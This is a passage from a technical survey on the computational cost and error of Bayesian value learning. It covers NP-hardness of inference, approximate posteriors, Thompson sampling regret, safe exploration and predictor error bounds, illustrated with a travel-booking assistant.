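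Earlier theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. One of them, by John Nachbar, assumes that for every random strategy, the class contains a deterministic one that makes only moves the random one would make with reasonable probability. The new class violates this assumption because some of its strategies are random in a way that no deterministic member can imitate at every step.

If the players don't know the game, ideal Bayesian behaviour is no longer enough, because a player may believe that exploring is too dangerous and never test that belief. The proof for this case uses Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis from the posterior, acts optimally for it over a long stretch, and then draws again. For any ε > 0, the probability that each player's policy is within ε of a best response to the others converges to 1.

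Some reflective oracles are limit computable, so these strategies are too. However, every player must use the same oracle, and oracles that satisfy the definition may resolve ties and assign missing probability differently. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming that people share an oracle, though they speculate that members of a common culture might come close. An assistant and its client have no obvious way to ensure that they share one. Even if they did, the assistant's strategy would only be a best response to the client's, which doesn't imply that the assistant has learned what she wants.

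### Agents that predict their own actions

In the standard setup, AIXI's decision process sits outside the world it models. A deployed assistant runs on a computer inside that world, and its actions are part of the data. The most direct way to account for this is to apply Solomonoff's prior to the history of actions and percepts together. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI and show that it can fail in a very simple world.

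In this world, every percept repeats the agent's last action. A person would spot the pattern after a few steps. But for some sequences of actions, the probability that the prior gives to the correct percept does not converge to 1. These sequences are uncomputable, so the whole history lies outside the prior's hypotheses, even though the percepts, which make up half of it, are trivial to predict.

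Rescaling the prior at each step, so that the options' probabilities sum to 1, repairs this failure. Wyeth and Hutter show that the rescaled version learns any deterministic environment in the class, whatever actions are taken, as long as the percepts never stop. It is not known whether this result extends to environments with randomness. It is also unclear how much the original failure matters in practice, because the proof relies on the worst possible actions, which joint AIXI might never choose.

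A reflective oracle lets an agent's hypotheses include its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. If two identical copies play the prisoner's dilemma once, each can infer that the other will make the same choice, so both cooperate. Standard game theory treats the choices as independent and recommends defection.

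The same inference could mislead a value learner. An assistant that overestimated how much its client resembles it would treat its own choice of a flight as evidence that she prefers flights. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents converge to near-optimal behaviour according to each agent's own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. This is weaker than a guarantee of optimal behaviour given how similar they really are.

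## How costly is a posterior that can be computed?

A finite model with computable probabilities always has a computable posterior, but the sum needed to compute it may have far too many terms to finish. Complexity theory gives strong reasons to think that many such models have no much faster method.

### Hiding a puzzle in a model

A Bayesian network is a standard way to write down a finite model with many variables. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of a few other variables, called its parents. A model of a client with 300 yes-or-no preferences may therefore need only a few thousand numbers, even though the preferences can combine in 2³⁰⁰ ways.

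In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. A polynomial-time algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give one for every problem in NP.

The usual proof hides a puzzle in a network. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, use constraint satisfaction, where a solver must give each variable a value so that certain pairs of variables have permitted combinations. The network has three layers:

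1. Each puzzle variable gets a random value, with all values equally likely.
2. For each constraint, a new variable is true if the two values form a permitted pair and false otherwise.
3. Further variables combine these results, so that a final variable A is true only if every constraint holds.

The probability of A is above zero exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Their example has four variables, each with three possible values, and four constraints. Three of the 81 assignments satisfy all the constraints, so A has probability 3/81, or about 0.037. A program can build the network quickly even for a puzzle with 300 variables, so a fast method for exact inference would also solve such puzzles quickly.

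### Approximate answers

A value learner rarely needs to know whether a tiny probability is exactly zero. If nothing has been observed, sampling gives a good estimate with little computation. Running the network 50,000 times estimates any probability to within 0.01 with at least 95% confidence, however many variables it has.

Conditioning on an observation removes this guarantee. Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* recounts a 1993 theorem by Paul Dagum and Michael Luby. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate every conditional probability to within a fixed error below 1/2, even with a single observation and at most three parents per variable. Always answering 0.5 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, so the theorem rules out any better general guarantee in polynomial time.

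A hypothetical example shows why. A coin toss decides whether a client cares about comfort or speed. If she cares about comfort, she takes the train only when A is true for a puzzle with 300 variables, each with three possible values. If she cares about speed, she takes the train with probability 9⁻³⁰⁰. The assistant sees her take the train.

If the puzzle has no solution, the posterior probability of comfort is 0. If it has at least one, A has probability at least 3⁻³⁰⁰, and the posterior is at least

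3⁻³⁰⁰/(3⁻³⁰⁰ + 9⁻³⁰⁰) = 1/(1 + 3⁻³⁰⁰)

This is within 10⁻¹⁴³ of 1, so an estimate with an error below 0.49 would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution. The assistant's booking decision is just as hard, since it depends only on whether the probability of comfort is above 1/3.

### Models that are easier

Inference is fast when a network has low treewidth, meaning that its dependencies form small clusters with few links between them. The standard algorithm takes time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the size of the network. Kwisthout and colleagues prove that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, no algorithm can handle arbitrary networks of large treewidth in polynomial time. The hypothesis is that certain logic problems take exponential time, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

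Probabilities far from 0 and 1 also help. According to *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (2013), sampling takes polynomial time when the observed or queried variables have no extreme conditional probabilities. Softmax choices with a moderate β meet this condition. But Kwisthout adds that the guarantee requires a limit on the number of observations, and without one the problem is NP-hard again. This matters for a value learner that watches someone for years, because many weak pieces of evidence can together encode a hard problem, just as one strong piece can.

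Continuous variables can make inference hard in an otherwise easy network. Some tree-like networks allow exact inference in linear time when every variable is discrete. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) proves that adding normally distributed variables makes inference NP-hard, and that approximation to within any error below 0.5 is hard too. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to a target. Normally distributed noise made the posterior computable in the earlier dial example, but it doesn't guarantee that a posterior can be computed quickly.

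*Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) describes an analysis of a model in which an observer infers a person's goals from her actions. Finding the most probable combination of goals is hard in general if she pursues many at once, but becomes tractable if that combination has high probability. Finding a "good enough" explanation is also NP-hard, under any reasonable definition of "good enough".

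### What NP-hardness implies

Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, so these results are conditional. If P ≠ NP, every inference algorithm either takes more than polynomial time on some networks or gives wrong answers on some. If P = NP, polynomial-time approximation would be possible, but exact inference might still be hard, because it involves counting solutions as well as finding one.

NP-hardness also describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular client's posterior is hard to compute, or that most are. Cryptography gives evidence about typical cases. Suppose a model draws two large random primes and reports their product. Simulating the model is easy, but sampling from the posterior over the primes, given the product, requires factoring it. Multiplication of this kind is a candidate one-way function, believed to be hard to reverse on typical inputs. Ackerman and colleagues trace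 the general argument to 1992 work by Ben-David, Chor, Goldreich and Luby. The argument needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, since problems could be hard in the worst case and still easy on average.

### Planning with a hidden state

A value learner also has to plan, and its best action may depend on everything it has seen. A plan must therefore cover every possible sequence of observations. With ten possible observations per step, there are 10²⁰ sequences after 20 steps.

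Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that optimal planning in a POMDP, the hidden-state model from the second section, is PSPACE-hard over a finite horizon. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and includes all of NP. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable over an infinite horizon, meaning that no program can always determine whether some plan is worth more than a given amount.

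If rewards are discounted, a program can still find an epsilon-optimal plan, as in the earlier case of a known environment, so only exact comparisons remain undecidable. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning discounts its rewards, so a program can find an epsilon-optimal pair of policies for any finite game, though it may take too long to be practical.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, notes that reducing the cooperative game to a POMDP also avoids a worse bound. General problems with two decision-makers and private information are NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve them, whether or not P = NP.

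The reduction puts an upper limit on the game's difficulty, but a particular game may be easier. The hidden parameter θ never changes, so if the human can reveal it with her first action without losing much reward, the robot faces an ordinary planning problem from then on.

### How much communication agreement takes

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the human and the robot start from a common prior. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) drops this assumption and asks how much agents must communicate to agree.

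There are N agents, including humans, and M objectives. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1 to every state in its own finite set of D states. Each agent has its own prior over those states and some private information about which one is actual. The agents exchange messages and update by Bayes' rule. They succeed if, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

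The main results assume unlimited computing power and noiseless, honest messages. They also assume that everyone knows which states each agent can initially tell apart. Nayebi proves that some priors and objectives require at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε) bits

under any method of communication. He also gives a method that always succeeds within the order of

M × N² × D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) messages

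The number of messages depends on D because the agents have different priors. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that two agents with a common prior need only on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. Nayebi's method first uses up to about N²D messages per objective to find a common prior. For 300 yes-or-no preferences, D is 2³⁰⁰.

His lower bound for all methods doesn't contain D. He also proves a narrower lower bound that does, M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε)), where ν measures how far apart the priors are. This second bound covers methods that first construct a common prior in a particular way and in which each bit changes the likelihoods by at most a constant factor. It also requires the agents' initial information to have a special structure.

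Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this depends on the number of objectives being enormous. For two agents, 100 objectives and ε = 0.01, the general lower bound is about 2,700 bits, up to a constant factor. Agreement also doesn't ensure that the score is right, since both agents can make the same mistake.

A separate theorem covers agents with limited computing power. They can learn about an objective only by evaluating it at individual states, and about one another's priors only by drawing samples. Their messages contain a small amount of noise. Nayebi proves that they can still agree, and his bound on the time this takes is exponential in D. In his worked example, two agents with a common prior and one objective have very loose targets, ε = δ = 1/2, but must also be hard to distinguish from ideal Bayesians. The bound on the number of samples and evaluations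 has about 19 trillion digits. The proof guarantees that this many steps are enough, but a better method might need far fewer.

Nayebi also gives a lower bound for agents that use this sampling method. If two priors differ by ν, the agents may need on the order of 1/ν samples before the first message. If ν is near e⁻ᴰ, the number of samples is exponential in D. Such a difference could concern one rare and dangerous state, and Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on states where safety is at stake. But priors this close give almost the same expected score to every objective before any evidence arrives. The example shows that a rare state is hard to find by sampling, which matters for agreement mainly if later evidence points to that state.

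### Three ways to approximate a posterior

Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour mostly use one of three approaches.

Markov chain Monte Carlo methods such as PolicyWalk take a random walk through the possible reward functions. In the long run, the walk visits each region in proportion to that region's posterior probability, so enough steps bring the samples as close to the exact posterior as desired. The user usually can't tell how many steps are enough. She can start several walks in different places and compare them. If they disagree, they have not run long enough, but even if they agree, they may all have missed the same region.

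Variational inference chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and searches for the member with the lowest KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the exact one. The algorithm can't compute this divergence, so it maximises a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

evidence lower bound = ln P(data) − KL divergence

For the travel assistant's approximation of 0.9 for comfort and 0.1 for speed, the bound is −1.04. The exact posterior would give ln 0.452 ≈ −0.79, and the gap of 0.25 is the divergence of the approximation from the exact posterior. In a large model the user sees only the bound, so she can check that it has stopped rising but not how much of the gap remains. The approximation can also drop a hypothesis, because the divergence in this direction stays finite.

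Amortized inference trains a neural network on many simulated people whose preferences are known. The network then gives an approximate posterior for a new record almost at once. Training reduces the average error over simulated records, and the user can test the network on fresh simulations. These tests provide little evidence of the network's accuracy for a real person who behaves unlike any simulated one.

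| Method | Error that more computation reduces | Error that may remain | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Distance between the samples and the exact posterior | Regions the walk has not reached | Whether separate walks agree |
| Variational inference | Distance from the best member of the chosen family | Distance between that member and the exact posterior | Whether the bound has stopped rising |
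| Amortized inference | Average error on simulated records | Error on records unlike the simulations | Accuracy on new simulations |

### A test against a reference posterior

Bajgar and colleagues compared two variational methods with a random walk on problems small enough for all three. Their own method infers Q*, the value of taking an action and then acting optimally, because the reward follows from it in one step:

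R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ × expected value of the best action in the next state

Computing Q* from rewards would require solving a planning problem for every reward function considered. ValueWalk, the reference method, also avoids this by computing rewards from Q*, but does so in a random walk. The other variational method, AVRIL, learns only a single estimate of Q*.

The test used 100 random grids of 64 squares, with an unknown reward on each square. An expert with β = 2 gave five demonstrations of five steps each. 5,000 samples from ValueWalk served as a proxy for the exact posterior. The table scales returns so that random actions score 0 and the best policy for the true rewards scores 100.

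| | ValueWalk | Q-based method | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Total variation distance from ValueWalk's predicted actions | 0 | 0.207 | 0.250 |
| Return when planning for the mean reward | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |
| Average return in the worst 10% of cases, when planning for those cases | 62.1 | 49.7 | 14.0 |

The last row measures returns under ValueWalk's posterior. AVRIL was overconfident, since its 90% intervals contained the true reward only about half the time. It was also very sensitive to one setting. In a separate nine-square example, a value of 0.1 left the posterior close to the prior, while 0.5 removed nearly all its uncertainty.

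The Q-based method's intervals were accurate, but this is a weak test on its own because the experimenters drew the true rewards from the prior. A method that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have captured about 90% of the true rewards. The approximation still differed noticeably from the reference, with a total variation distance of 0.207. This difference worsened results only slightly when planning for the mean reward, but more when planning for bad cases, which depend on the tails of the posterior.

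No reference posterior was available for the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders. The Q-based method scored 19.7 and 701 on them, close to the 20.0 and 740 of IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no posterior over rewards. The Q-based method also predicted unseen expert actions better. Both checks concern behaviour, and many different posteriors over rewards could produce the same scores and predictions.

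## How close must an approximate posterior be to protect a decision?

The harm from an error in the posterior depends on how much is at stake. When no outcome is extremely good or bad, a small total variation distance between the approximate and exact posteriors guarantees a small loss.

Suppose every utility lies in a range of width R, and the approximate posterior is at total variation distance d from the exact one. We can turn one posterior into the other by moving a total probability of d between hypotheses. Each unit of probability moved changes an action's expected utility by at most R, so any action's expected utility differs by at most dR between the two posteriors.

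Let a be the best action under the exact posterior and b the best under the approximate one. Then

exact value of a ≤ approximate value of a + dR ≤ approximate value of b + dR ≤ exact value of b + 2dR

The system picks b, so it loses at most 2dR. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Serialization Tax in Shared-Latent Exchangeable Decisions*, prove this bound for utilities between 0 and 1. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) uses the same bound to argue for using total variation rather than KL divergence when utilities are bounded, because KL divergence can be very large between distributions that lead to almost equally good decisions.

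For the travel assistant, R is 2. When its approximation gives comfort a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.584, d is 0.316 and the bound is 1.26. The actual loss is zero, because the assistant books the train either way.

A much smaller error can change the booking. The assistant prefers the train only when the probability of comfort is above 1/3, so it books a flight if the exact probability is 0.34 and the approximate one is 0.33. Under the exact posterior the train is worth 0.68 and the flight 0.66, so choosing the flight loses 0.02, which is within the bound of 0.04.

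No smaller general bound is possible. Suppose the right trip is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the exact probability of comfort is 0.51, and the approximation puts it just under 0.5. The assistant then picks the trip with an expected value of 0.49 over the one with 0.51, and the loss of 0.02 is almost exactly 2dR.

### Right about each preference, wrong about both

The distance between the approximate and exact posteriors must be measured jointly over everything the decision depends on. Suppose the exact posterior gives probability 1/2 that a client likes both hiking and sailing, and 1/2 that the client likes neither. An approximation that treats the two preferences as independent gives each one the correct probability of 1/2, but gives "both" only 1/4. If a combined holiday is worth booking only when the probability of "both" is above 0.4, an assistant using this approximation wrongly rejects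 it. The approximation has zero error for each preference alone, but its total variation distance from the exact posterior for the pair is 0.5.

Many variational methods assume independence of this kind because it simplifies the calculation. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect using film ratings, where a system had to judge whether enough films in a group would suit a user. They used a score to select cases where shared uncertainty was likely to matter. In those cases, methods that kept the shared uncertainty raised average utility from 0.696 to 0.723 on one data set and from 0.691 to 0.715 on another. Across all cases, the gain was only 0.006 to 0.012.

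### Rare hypotheses with very large losses

The bound becomes useless when R is very large. Suppose one hypothesis has probability 0.001 and implies a loss of one million, while the others imply no loss. The exact expected loss is 1,000. If an approximation drops this hypothesis and rescales the rest, its expected loss is zero. A precaution that costs 500 and prevents the harm is then worth buying under the exact posterior but not under the approximate one.

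The total variation distance is only 0.001, and the KL divergence from the approximate to the exact posterior is ln(1/0.999), also about 0.001. The bound on the loss is 2 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 2,000, which is correct but too large to be useful. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would require a total variation distance of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. Getting that guarantee from Pinsker's inequality would require a KL divergence of at most 5 × 10⁻¹³. If losses have no upper limit, no positive total variation distance is small enough to guarantee a bound.

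The KL divergence from exact to approximate is infinite here because the approximation drops a hypothesis. If the approximation instead gives that hypothesis a probability of 10⁻⁹, the divergence falls to about 0.013, but the approximate expected loss is 0.001 instead of 1,000. A small KL divergence in either order therefore doesn't rule out a serious error.

### Fitting one peak

Variational inference usually minimises the divergence from the approximate posterior to the exact one, so it can be expected to drop hypotheses. Suppose the exact posterior is an equal mixture of two Gaussians whose centres are ten standard deviations apart. A single Gaussian that matches one of them has a divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while the best Gaussian centred between them has a divergence of about 3.3. The method therefore fits one peak and leaves out the other, which holds half the probability.

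The divergence can also be a poor guide to the error in the mean. Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2018), in *Practical bounds on the error of Bayesian posterior approximations*, construct two Gaussians with a divergence of 5 whose means are more than 148 of the approximation's standard deviations apart. The means differ by only about one of the exact posterior's standard deviations, so the approximation's main fault is that it is 148 times too narrow. A system that relied on the approximation's uncertainty would be far too confident.

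Wasserstein distance avoids some of these problems. It measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) notes that if a function's slope is at most L and the Wasserstein distance is ε, the function's expected values under the two distributions differ by at most εL. In the dropped-hypothesis example, if we measure the distance between hypotheses by the difference in their losses, the Wasserstein distance is 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000, which equals the expected loss that the approximation misses.

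Wasserstein distance is usually too hard to compute, so Huggins and colleagues bound it with quantities that variational methods can estimate. Their method draws samples from the approximation, so in practice it could miss a region to which the approximation gives very little probability.

Another option is to fit the approximation to the decision. *Variational Bayesian Decision-making for Continuous Utilities* (2019) does this and reports consistently higher expected utility but a worse evidence lower bound. Unbounded losses remain difficult because they require further approximations that make the method's decisions worse.

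### Acting on a sample

So far, the system has made one decision from a given posterior. A system that acts repeatedly also affects what it learns, so even a small error can cause lasting harm.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke studied this for Thompson sampling, which here draws a new hypothesis from the updated posterior before each choice. Under the exact posterior, each option's chance of being chosen equals the probability that it is the best. *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization* (2026) explains that this works because the sampled hypothesis and the truth have the same posterior distribution. The value the sampled hypothesis gives to the chosen option therefore equals, on average, the true value of the best option.

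The setting is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. Regret is the total reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. The average loss per choice falls towards zero if regret is sublinear in the number of choices, but not if it is linear.

*Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference* (Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke, 2019) introduces the problem with an example in which option 1 has an average reward of 0.6 and option 2 has 0.5. Individual rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2 around these averages. The prior is misleading, with means of 0.1 for option 1 and 0.9 for option 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. One approximate posterior is always too wide and the other too narrow. The last row of the table follows from these numbers.

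| | Exact posterior | Too wide | Too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation compared with the exact one | 1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| KL divergence | 0 | 2, from exact to approximate | 1.5, from approximate to exact |
| Chance that the first choice is option 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 0.008% |

In 1,000 simulations of 100 choices each, both approximations had more regret on average than exact sampling. The wide one kept trying option 2 after the evidence had turned against it. The narrow one mostly stayed with option 2 and learned little about option 1. Both failures would eventually end, because both approximations narrow along with the exact posterior and would try each option often enough.

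### Small errors that never stop costing

Phan and colleagues prove that other approximations can cause linear regret even when their errors are arbitrarily small. They measure error with α-divergences, a family that includes KL divergence in both directions.

In one construction, the learner explores too much. At every step, the approximation divides the probability that option 1 is better by a number r slightly above 1 and gives the remainder to option 2. The KL divergence from exact to approximate is at most ln r. If option 1 is better, the learner still picks option 2 with probability at least 1 − 1/r, regardless of the evidence. With a divergence bound of 0.01, that is about 1% of choices. If the options differ by 0.1, the learner loses about 0.001 per choice, or 1,000 over a million choices. The small error keeps the loss per choice small, as the total variation bound guarantees.

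The other construction explores too little, and it can be much worse for an individual client. Suppose the assistant doesn't know how much a client enjoys flights or how trains compare, and its prior treats these two unknowns as independent. The prior gives a 0.99 probability that flights are better, but this client prefers trains. The approximation drops every hypothesis in which trains are better, so its KL divergence from the exact posterior is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01.

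The assistant books a flight. The result shows how much she enjoys flights but not how trains compare, so the exact probability that flights are better stays at 0.99. The approximation's error also stays at 0.01, but the assistant never books a train, and she loses the full difference between the two on every trip.

The total variation bound still holds for each booking, so under the exact posterior, a single flight's expected utility is at most 0.02R below that of the best choice. But the bound doesn't count the value of what a train journey would have revealed. Exact Thompson sampling would at first book a train on about one trip in a hundred, and would learn from it. Averaged over the prior, the harm is limited because only one client in a hundred prefers trains, but the harm to that client continues indefinitely.

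### Forced exploration as a repair

Phan and colleagues repair the second kind of failure by occasionally choosing an option at random. The probability of a random choice has to fall towards zero, so that random choices become a negligible share of the total, but slowly enough that they never stop. A probability of 1/t at step t meets both conditions, and gives about 5 random choices in the first 100 steps and 14 in the first million.

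Because the learner keeps trying every option, the exact posterior puts more and more probability on the best one. An approximation with a bounded KL divergence from the exact posterior must then do the same. For example, if that divergence is at most 1 and the exact probability that option 2 is best has fallen to 10⁻⁶, the approximation can give it at most about 0.095. At 10⁻¹², the limit is about 0.043. Regret is therefore sublinear for any fixed bound on the divergence, even a large one, though the improvement may be slow.

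The same repair cannot fix the construction that explores too much, since that learner already has enough evidence and still chooses wrongly. As the theory predicts, random choices in the simulations reduced the regret of the narrow approximation but not of the wide one. They also helped a variational method on a problem with 50 options, where about 250 of the 3,000 choices were random.

### What later work adds

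A stronger accuracy requirement can make forced exploration unnecessary. Huang, Lam and Zhang (2024), in *Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits*, study problems in which reward is a linear function of an option's known features. They require bounds on two α-divergences. One becomes infinite if the approximation drops a hypothesis that the exact posterior keeps, and the other grows without limit if the approximation keeps giving substantial probability to hypotheses that the exact posterior has ruled out. With both bounded, regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of choices, as it does with exact inference, but with larger constants. They also prove that regret can still be linear if only one is bounded.

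A designer can also make the error shrink as evidence accumulates by using Langevin methods, a kind of Markov chain Monte Carlo that follows the slope of the posterior with added noise. *Isoperimetry is All We Need* (2024) proves sublinear regret for Langevin sampling in a broad class of reinforcement learning problems, and notes that approximate samplers generally lack such guarantees. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) derives a regret guarantee by analysing the repeated updates as one continuing process.

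For a trained network, the error may not shrink. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, use a network to fill in the outcomes the learner hasn't seen, then choose the action that looks best on the completed data. With rewards between 0 and 1, their regret bound per choice is the bound for exact sampling plus

√(2 × the network's excess prediction loss)

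The excess is the extra log loss compared with the true distribution, added up over every option and every step of a task. The second term doesn't fall as the learner makes more choices, and they show that a penalty of this kind is unavoidable in bandits. In their experiments, which had 10 options and 500 steps, keeping the penalty to 0.1 per choice would require a total excess of only 0.005, or one millionth per prediction. In practice the method did better than one might expect from its bound, and it beat simpler ways of choosing actions with the same network.

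Prediction alone is easier to protect. *Fast rates in Bayesian online learning with approximate posteriors* (Ohn, 2026) shows that the loss added by approximation can depend on the approximation error multiplied by the exact posterior's distance from the truth, plus the error squared. If both the error and the distance shrink as 1/√t, the total added loss over T predictions grows only as log T, whereas it would grow as √T if it were proportional to the error alone. But this result applies to a learner that sees every outcome it predicts, and the assistant that never books a train gets no evidence about trains.

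### When a mistake is permanent

Forced exploration relies on the learner being able to recover from every bad choice. An assistant that occasionally books a flight at random may inconvenience its client. But if it could also give up the lease on her flat, a single random choice could do lasting damage.

Exploring with probability 1/t at step t makes such a choice almost certain. With two options, one of them harmful, the chance that random exploration has picked the harmful one is about 94% after 100 steps and 99.9% after a million. The regret guarantee would not properly account for this, because in a bandit problem a bad choice reduces the reward only at that step and leaves later options unchanged.

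*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that sublinear regret is impossible in general environments without some assumption that the agent can recover from mistakes. A weaker standard, asymptotic optimality, only requires the agent to end up doing as well as possible from wherever it is. An agent in a trap meets this standard automatically, since all its actions are equally bad. To meet it in every environment, an agent has to explore possible traps in case one contains something valuable.

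Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a general version in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Suppose an agent explores enough to become asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and no course of action in its actual environment brings near-maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left unable to reach the situations that could destroy it. The result covers exact Thompson sampling over all computable environments, so a better posterior would not remove the danger.

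A designer could restrict random choices to a list of options known to be reversible. This is reasonable when the list comes from outside the learner, such as a rule that it may experiment with seat reservations but not with leases. If the learner draws up the list from its own approximate posterior, the error that made exploration necessary can also make it unsafe. If the approximation has dropped the only hypothesis that predicts a harm, the learner will classify the harmful option as safe to try. Cohen and colleagues instead have a human mentor choose the exploratory actions, which is a form of deference.

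## How much does error in a learned predictor cost an agent that plans with it?

Unlike the approximate posteriors in the previous section, a neural network usually doesn't assign explicit probabilities to hypotheses. It outputs predictions, and whatever it has learned about the hypotheses is implicit in those predictions. Training can still push them towards the predictions of an exact Bayesian.

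The method is a form of amortized inference that uses data simulated from a prior over worlds. A world is any process that generates a sequence, such as one client's travel habits. The network learns to predict each symbol of a sequence from the earlier ones. The penalty for a prediction is −log₂ of the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. The Bayesian mixture, which weights each world's prediction by its posterior probability, has the lowest possible average penalty.

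Real networks do not reach the minimum. Let η be the excess penalty in bits, summed over a whole sequence and averaged over the prior. It equals the KL divergence from the mixture to the network's distribution over sequences. Two papers from October 2026 work out the effects of this excess. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studies a predictor that only observes, and *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) studies an agent that plans with its predictions.

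### A small average error in a rare world

Li and Teng take the difference between the true and predicted probability of each possible next symbol, square it, and add up the squares over all symbols and all steps. If the true world has prior probability w, they prove that

total squared error ≤ 1.097 × (log₂(1/w) + η/w)

If w is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million, and η is 0.001 bits, the first term in the brackets is 20 and the second is about 1,049, so the bound is about 1,172. The corresponding bound for the exact mixture is about 14.

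The division by w arises because η is an average over worlds. A mistake made in only one world in a million adds only a millionth of its size to η, so a network can make many such mistakes while η stays small. For example, suppose one client in 2²⁰ starts with a few choices that no other client would make, and then always takes the train. An exact Bayesian would recognise her from those first choices. A network could match the exact mixture everywhere else but give each of her next 1,048 trips a 50:50 forecast. Each of these forecasts adds 2⁻²⁰ bits to η, for a total below 0.001, but has a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, for a total of 524.

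In the universal mixture, w is roughly 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for the world. Each additional bit of K adds 1 to the first term and doubles the second. Li and Teng prove that errors can grow this fast. For any η above zero, there are infinitely many computable worlds in which some predictor within η of the mixture has an error of order K + η × 2ᴷ.

Their proof needs an opening string that is almost as improbable under the mixture as the world itself. They consider strings made of m ones, a zero and m more bits. There are 2ᵐ such strings but fewer than 2ᵐ programs shorter than m bits, so at least one string has no program that short. The chosen world prints this string and then zeros forever. Because none of the strings is the beginning of another, the mixture can't give this string much more probability than it gives the chosen world.

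The theorem allows a different bad predictor for each world, so it doesn't imply that one network fails in all of them. The upper bound is at least finite, so even in a rare world the errors can't stay the same size forever.

### The same error on average

Li and Teng prove that, on average over worlds drawn from the prior, replacing the exact mixture with the network adds at most 0.69η to the expected squared error, or about 0.0007 in the example. The unlucky client's 524 is consistent with this bound because she is one client in 2²⁰ and adds only 0.0005 to the average.

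This is because the mixture's prediction is the posterior-weighted mean of the worlds' predictions. The average squared distance from a set of points to any point equals their average squared distance from their mean, plus the squared distance from that mean to the point. The first term is also present under exact Bayesian prediction, so only the second comes from the network's error.

Li and Teng suggest that this contrast helps explain why language models do well on benchmarks that average over many tasks but can fail badly on unusual ones. For value learning, the contrast means an assistant could serve almost everyone well but be useless to someone with rare preferences, even after she has made them obvious.

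Between these extremes are groups of worlds. Suppose a group makes up a fraction f of the training distribution. Compared with an exact Bayesian who knows that the world belongs to the group, the network's average extra error within it is at most

0.69 × (√log₂(1/f) + √(η/f))²

With η = 0.001, this is about 12 for a group that makes up a thousandth of the training data. Raising the group's share to a tenth, with η unchanged, would lower it to about 2.6. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add extra or synthetic data for important but rare tasks. But the designer has to know which groups matter, and performance can still be poor in an individual world within the group.

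They also sketch two changes to the training objective. If the training data carry category labels, the network can minimise its excess loss on the worst category instead of its average excess loss. Without labels, it can raise the loss on each sequence to a higher power and minimise the average, which penalises very bad predictions more heavily. Squaring the loss replaces η/w with its square root, so 1,049 would become about 32. However, η then measures the excess in the squared loss, and the bound gains a term that grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

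### Rarely tried actions

An agent's choices determine which of its predictions matter. Its training data come from a training policy, but it may act very differently after deployment. For episodes of fixed length, Suwandi defines η as the network's excess loss when it predicts the world's responses to the training policy's actions.

His coverage coefficient κ is the maximum, over every history h and action a, of the probability that the deployed policy reaches h and takes a, divided by the probability that the training policy does. Both probabilities are calculated under the mixture. If the training policy booked only night trains in one episode out of 100, and the deployed assistant always does so, κ is 100. The KL divergence from the mixture to the network can be up to κη on the episodes that the deployed policy produces.

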